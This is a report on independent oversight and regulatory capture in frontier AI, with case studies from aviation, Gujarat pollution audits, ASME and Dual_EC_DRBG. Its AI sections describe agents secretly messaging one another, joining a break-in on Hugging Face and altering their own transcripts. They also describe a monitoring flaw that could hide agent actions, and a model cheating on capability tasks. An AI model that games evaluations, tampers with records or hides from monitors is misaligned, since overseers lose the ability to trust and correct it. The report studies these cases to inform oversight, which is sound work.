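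Congress addressed both the missing information and the pressure in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information without being asked, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and can talk to them directly, and it can fine a manager who interferes with their work. The disclosure requirement is probably the most useful of these measures for AI, because an outside evaluator is even less likely than the FAA was to know what to ask.

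A disclosure law can't make a company report what it doesn't know, though. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon, but everyone survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken the panel out so that others could repair rivets, and someone had put it back without its four bolts. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so Boeing could not tell investigators who had done the work. FAA inspectors then spent six weeks examining production, and Boeing failed 33 of their 89 product audits, according to The New York Times.

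The FAA still delegates to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, after years in which FAA inspectors had issued them all. Alternating is sensible because the agency can compare Boeing's weeks with its own. Earlier that month, the FAA had proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations by Boeing. It alleged that in one of them a Boeing employee had pressed an FAA representative to sign off an aircraft that the representative thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

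### Getting people to report

Aviation also has two schemes that have brought out a great deal of information. The older one grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines' pilots did not hear about it.

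NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of that crash, has collected around two million reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension if they have no other recent violation. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the report as evidence, and NASA returns the identifying part of the form to the person who filed it. The protections don't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record a violation if it learns of one from another source.

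The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007, does something similar for companies. Airlines contribute aircraft recorder data and pilots' internal safety reports to a pool run by MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government. MITRE's analysts can find problems too rare for any one airline to notice. An airline can compare itself with the average but cannot look up a named competitor. The FAA sees results without identities and has agreed not to use them to punish anyone.

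Neither scheme guarantees that someone will act on the data it collects. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing data and found more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners there had come uncomfortably close. The schemes also mostly collect data on aircraft already in service, so the FAA would have learned little from them about Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS.

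AI has no close equivalent to either. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information with each other, but no US regulator has promised not to use a developer's reports against it, and no neutral body holds the developers' logs. Individual staff also have weak protection. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them publicly said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is the problem NASA's scheme was meant to solve for pilots. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about catastrophic risks, but it does not cover talking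 to an outside evaluator.

### What evaluators get to see

Without such reports, outsiders learn about frontier models mainly through the access developers give them. It varies a lot:

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for customers | Abilities that the safeguards block, and any danger before release |
| Model without safeguards, before release | What the model could do for someone who defeats the safeguards | How the company trained it and how it behaves in internal use |
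| Internal logs and documents | What models actually did, and the evidence behind the developer's claims | Records that the developer did not keep or hand over |
| Staff and internal systems | Context, and problems the evaluator had not thought to ask about | Whatever the staff don't know |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Time is often the tightest constraint. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

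Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. At AL1, an evaluator can send prompts, read the answers and see minimal documentation. At AL2, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal values, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and gets substantial information. At AL3, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model and retrain it. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas AVERI's assurance levels are grades for the finished audit.

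The EU code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues match its phrase "best practice" to AL1, the shallowest of the three access levels, and suggest that level for minor updates or low-risk models. Developers have legitimate reasons to resist deeper access. An evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities can sometimes work out its size, and one who works for several companies may carry ideas between them. Suggested remedies include controlled interfaces that let evaluators run deeper tests without receiving the model's parameters, but some privacy tools are still too slow and awkward for routine use at this scale.

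An outside body can learn as much from a developer's documents as from its model. For METR's review of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. In May 2026, METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, on the risks of automated AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026), partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, a weakness that nobody could have found by testing the model.

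### What the Hugging Face logs showed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to the most detailed outside look yet at a developer's internal logs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

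OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

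Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by another method. They looked for clues about the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their reasoning logs showed that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, but someone who saw only the break-in would probably have concluded that they were stealing answers.

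The logs did not explain themselves, however. Wijk and colleagues at first took the word "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need:

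1,300 × 750,000 ÷ 250 = 3.9 million minutes

This is about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The researchers therefore had to leave most of the reading to AI assistants, which missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that these assistants lied.

They also found that agents had tampered with at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small tests, and more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. Accident investigators don't normally face this problem with an aircraft's flight recorder.

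OpenAI also defined the dates in scope and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last omission looks more serious now. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before publication and had no remit to check it.

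The researchers could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, search the training data and interview staff. Wijk and colleagues did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although the report states that it notes every redaction important to its conclusions.

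Still, OpenAI twice invited the team back after the team pointed out gaps in the data. The first set had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The later set covered nearly every agent that used the message board. The team checked this by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript that produced each one. An overseer who can ask for more data and test whether it is complete is in a much better position than one who only receives a fixed set.

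### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". METR had already spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they did not verify its fixes.

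Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Anthropic later gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

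On 16 November, OpenAI announced its programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

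The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ most on conversations with staff:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Company laptops and internal tools, roughly as for risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves a list, and Apollo must involve the company before substantive talks with anyone else |
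| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The details on Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Both evaluators may tell readers about redactions. But the blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under a rule like this, the 2012 simulator result might have stayed unpublished as long as Boeing declined to confirm it.

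In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) The critics are right that the assessors lack employee-like access, but they have far more access than any outsider had a year earlier, and the law did not require OpenAI to grant it.

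Even when an outside body has very deep access, the public may learn little. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some of the findings that most shaped METR's view of the risk were redacted, so the public has to trust METR's judgement. California is considering state-licensed verifiers who would work inside the laboratories, and they could at least show such findings to a regulator.

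### When the developer does not know either

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks the model could handle. METR had a version without safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

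Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such runs, which made a very large difference to the result.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person a full day. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate can be below, at or above one half, so a day can be longer than its time horizon, equal to it or shorter. The last two columns give METR's actual results for Sol:

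| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10 (30 per cent) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 (50 per cent) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70 per cent) | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If a law set a limit of 40 hours, whether Sol passed would depend on a scoring rule that legislators had probably never thought about. Nobody, including OpenAI, had seen how Sol would do on those tasks without cheating, so more documents from OpenAI would not have helped. Better tasks might help, as might a way to stop the model cheating without making it perform worse.

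METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and, because its own measurement had failed, partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published summary. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

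METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaves less, its developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an evaluator can't determine which happened from tests before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to try to find out.

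## Does the body come to serve those it checks?

An evaluator with deep access to a developer's systems learns more than one that only tests the finished model, but it also has more to lose if the developer stops inviting it back. Over time it may become more lenient, perhaps without anyone intending it. This is one form of capture, which is easy to allege but hard to prove. In capture, money, staff or dependence on information leads an overseer to favour the interests of those it oversees over the public's.

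### What would count as evidence

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known version of the theory, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out new competitors can be worth millions to each existing company, but it costs each customer too little to be worth campaigning against. In one test, Stigler looked at US states' weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many lorries, and in states where railways carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete.

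Stigler looks at who gains from a rule, but an industry can also gain from a good rule. Airlines, for example, benefit when passengers trust aircraft. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should state a view of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry wanted this shift and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation, and "weak" if the regulation still helps but less than it should. Most complaints about AI oversight allege weak capture, which is a reason to reform an oversight body rather than abolish it.

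On this test, the presence of industry experts on a committee proves very little. Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers helped write aviation's software standard, which includes a coverage test whose cost many developers called exorbitant. A committee that served only its members would probably have dropped that test. (Stigler might have replied that established suppliers sometimes welcome a cost that newcomers can't afford.)

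The stricter test is hard to apply because people rarely write down their intentions. An overseer may also sincerely share the industry's assumptions, as engineers who visited Davis-Besse may have shared the belief that boric acid on a hot reactor lid was fairly harmless. The test is useful for judging a past decision, but someone designing a new body can't wait for proof of intent and has to ask what pressures its staff will face.

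### Fees, careers, information and seats

Fees are the most obvious pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many AI assessors are small organisations, so they can depend heavily on one company's regular contracts. It compares this with Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

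An evaluator can refuse fees and still depend on developers. METR says on its website that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the companies to keep working with them.

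This admission is useful because an evaluator has little to gain from making it. It is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that METR has softened a finding, and METR had published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report only five months earlier. Questions that an evaluator decided not to ask are harder to detect than softened findings.

Assessors' careers can also create conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it, often because they can't yet sell them, and that others may later take jobs at companies they assessed. The field is so small that nearly everyone has some connection. Miles Brundage, who founded the audit institute AVERI, worked at OpenAI for seven years, and AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for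 independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees those donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability, which is plausible. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked in the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

Studies of other agencies have found mixed effects when officials may later move to private jobs. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that the prospect of a private job seemed, on the whole, to make them enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps because doing so showed off their skill. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether future employers want a tough expert or a friendly one.

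A company gains influence over its overseer when it is the overseer's only source of information, as the FAA found with Boeing's delegated engineers. Committee seats let a company's staff help write a standard or, as happened on ASME's boiler committee, decide what an existing one means.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence on fees comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat, which has required yearly audits of plants with a high potential for pollution since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards were strong on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

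However, plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around two cities for a reformed scheme that ran for two years. Each chosen plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

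In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average the same:

¼ × 35,000 + ¼ × 40,000 + ½ × 52,500 = 45,000

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the ordinary scheme, whose auditors did not expect it. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, the share of readings just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it) was:

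| Scheme | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks showed that true emissions did not. Under the ordinary scheme, 59 per cent of the back-checks were over the limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors' own readings. The back-checks therefore rule out two explanations for the cluster that would mean the auditors were honest. One is that plants cleaned up only as far as the law required. The other is that the standard was captured, because the industry had persuaded the regulator to choose a limit that it could just meet.

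Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the ordinary scheme falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both schemes at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the difference came from the scheme itself rather than from better auditors joining it.

The plants responded to truthful audits by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary), mostly in waste water and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the board was likely to impose serious penalties only for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than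 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself. They put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

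### What carries over to AI

The most worrying result for AI is that auditors in the ordinary scheme made up data despite certification, rotation and the threat of losing their licences. California's new independence rules rely on similar safeguards, and developers there can still choose their verifiers.

Back-checks would be harder in AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and expect a similar reading. METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted the model's cheating, so two evaluators could disagree by that much without either being dishonest. A back-check on a frontier model would have to repeat the first evaluator's procedure on the same version, using that evaluator's full records.

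A 20 per cent checking rate also deters much less when there are few audits. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had roughly this chance that a back-check would cover at least one of them:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If each falsified audit had a 20% chance of being caught, a verifier that falsified two audits of frontier developers would have only a 36% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The government would have to repeat a much larger share of the audits to make detection likely. That might be feasible because there are so few developers, and ARI's plan already has government staff doing some of the examinations in every risk area.

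Random assignment also works less well with a handful of developers and a handful of qualified evaluators, who will keep meeting each other. Learning how a developer's systems work takes a long time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client is expensive. A central fund can replace a developer's fees, but the verifier still needs the developer's cooperation, and a company that dislikes its assigned verifier can be slow to hand over documents.

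The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the board could cut off their electricity. No US agency has similar power over a developer whose model fails an audit. Honest reports would still inform customers and courts, but there is no reason to expect them to affect developers as much as they affected the dirtiest plants.

### A boiler code used against a rival

In a case that reached the US Supreme Court, most of the harm came through committee seats. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that is formally advisory, but federal regulations and many state and local laws incorporate parts of it. One part covers low-water cutoffs, which stop the fuel supply before a boiler runs dry. Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, a summary of an earlier appeal in the case, identifies McDonnell & Miller as the longtime leading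 manufacturer of these devices. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, developed a new kind of cutoff with a time delay and won one of McDonnell & Miller's customers.

James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller sent ASME a letter asking whether a cutoff with a feature like Hydrolevel's would satisfy the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared an "unofficial response" that in effect declared the product unsafe. The response went out on ASME's stationery, signed by a full-time ASME employee. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but buyers remained wary even after the committee replied.

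In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found ASME liable under antitrust law, although ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The majority reasoned that customers trusted the letter because of ASME's reputation, and that ASME was best placed to prevent abuse of that reputation. It also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had ratified, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did. The parties later settled for $4.75 million.

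This case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, because the court record shows both the intent and the action. However, it benefited one company at a competitor's expense, rather than the industry as a whole. James and Hardin also didn't need to change the code. They only had to control the answer to a question about it, which is much easier than getting a biased clause past a full committee.

A balanced membership would not have stopped them, since the full committee did not see the letter until after the answer went out. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an ethics column for civil engineers, defends industry participation as ethical and valuable when a committee balances the interested parties and its members disclose their interests and act in good faith. It became public only later that James had helped draft the letter. The practical lesson is to have people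 with no stake in the product answer such questions, and to publish the answers with their authors' names.

The EU code of practice needs this kind of protection too, because large developers in its Signatory Taskforce could favour interpretations that suit their own methods and are expensive for smaller developers. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which reduces the risk, provided its staff know enough to recognise a self-serving interpretation.

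### An encryption standard that another agency wrote

Pressure on a standards body can also come from inside the state. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. If an eavesdropper can predict these numbers, the encryption offers no protection, however strong the rest of it is.

The method used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point. Multiplying is easy, but working out the multiplier from the two points is practically impossible. The generator held a secret number *s*. It calculated *s*Q and output most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculated *s*P, whose horizontal coordinate became the next secret number.

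Suppose that whoever chose the two points picked Q, multiplied it by a number *d* to get P, and kept *d*. Anyone who knows *d* can take the point *s*Q, which the generator has almost revealed, and calculate:

*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P

This gives them the next secret number, from which they can compute everything the generator will output afterwards. The generator hides only 16 bits of each coordinate, so an eavesdropper has to try at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, which a computer does almost instantly.

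Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, though they could not tell whether anyone had *d*. NIST had kept the method despite a warning in 2004, when one of its cryptographers asked a contractor on the project where Q came from and learned that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it.

In September 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. NIST advised people in 2013 to stop using the method and removed it from its recommendations over the next two years. No public evidence proves that the NSA kept *d*, but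 most cryptographers now suspect that it did.

NIST's dependence on the NSA for information had much the same effect as regulatory capture, although NIST does not oversee the NSA. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which employed far more cryptographers. In 2014 an outside committee that reviewed the affair recommended that NIST hire more experts of its own so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

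The NSA's role in deciding which AI models count as covered frontier models raises the same problem, as does White House influence over CAISI. The AI case is also worse because the government's framework for testing frontier models is still secret. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method.

### Counting seats and asking experts

Most evidence of industry influence on AI rules is weaker than any of this. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, classed 55 per cent of 143 members of the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI as representing companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent as representing civil society. But industry was in the minority in the questionnaire that the European Commission cites.

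The two counts cover different people and sort them differently. A self-employed consultant could count as an independent in one and a corporate representative in the other. Corporate Europe Observatory wants to show that industry dominates, and the Commission wants to defend a process it relies on, so each has a reason to prefer its own categories.

Neither count would prove capture, even if it were exact. A better study would follow individual clauses from draft to final text, recording who proposed each change and whether it weakened the requirement. ANEC's dispute over hot appliances is the kind of case to look for. An outsider can't easily do this for the AI standards without knowing who employs the experts.

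Kevin Wei and colleagues took a different approach in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry might capture it. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions get attention) | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
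| Academic capture (influence over researchers, for example by funding them) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (deference to prestigious companies and people) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These are counts of opinions from a small group, and they can't show how much any channel changed a policy. Still, the influence that the experts mentioned most often comes before anyone has written a standard or hired an auditor, so rules on auditors' conflicts of interest don't address it.

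The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. The first outcome is easy to miss if one looks only at existing bodies, because an industry may have persuaded legislators not to create an overseer.

### Which remedies have support

State assignment of auditors has the best evidence because it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly, so a state that adopts assignment for AI would have few examples to copy. The EU has moved partway toward assignment, since the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

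AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk would lose money if it went easy on a dangerous developer. This is an advantage over a fee-paid auditor, but an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. It would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that costs ten times that limit from one that costs a hundred times as much.

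Pooled fees would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one client. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel-Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, pay for audits with pooled industry fees, and match auditors to developers as a neutral intermediary. The proposal is fairly close to the reformed scheme in Gujarat, and it would also give new audit firms income that doesn't depend on a developer's favour.

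The clearinghouse's weak point is that its fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, so the clearinghouse would hear mostly from companies with less to hide. Congress could make the fee compulsory or offer members valuable benefits, such as access to government contracts.

The clearinghouse would also have to withstand political pressure. Garcia and Siegel-Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and partly for that reason they want private auditors under government oversight. But a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure a government-overseen clearinghouse, for example to accredit or reject particular auditors. Assigning accredited auditors by public lottery would at least give officials less discretion over which auditor examines which developer.

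Cooling-off periods are cheaper and easier to enact, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that an auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it has provided to the company. It cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to have independent audits. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. A similar rule for AI would deal with the kind of conflict Arthur Andersen had. Cooling-off periods for individuals changing jobs could drive people out of a field that already has too few. It would be sensible to keep those periods short, and also to bar people from assessing any company in which they own shares.

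Reserving board seats for the public helps keep an oversight body independent of the industry, but the public governors' own independence has to be maintained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis wanted to copy, must have more public governors than industry ones. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. The board then keeps its public majority on paper while its priorities move towards the industry's.

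Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Sharing results would partly substitute for back-checks and needs no new agency. It would not work if developers could redact what a second evaluator needs to repeat the test.

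## Who answers when the body is wrong?

Even an overseer that nobody has captured will sometimes be wrong. It may pass a model whose safeguards then fail, or write a test that measures the wrong thing. What should happen next is usually called accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that the word has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly.

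For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. So the questions to ask about any translation body are who must explain, to whom, about what, and with what consequence. Bovens also asks why the actor feels obliged to explain, and treats consequences as part of the definition. The consequence can be a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation, but if no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information.

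Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. A developer can publish a long safety report without having to answer anyone's questions about it. Accountability can also happen in private, as when utilities' chief executives answer to one another for their INPO ratings.

Independence is different again, because it concerns who can put pressure on the body. A judge is independent if a minister can't dismiss them over an unwelcome ruling, but they still have to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. The US centre for AI testing is nearly the opposite, because officials can remove its director within days but outsiders can't make it explain an evaluation.

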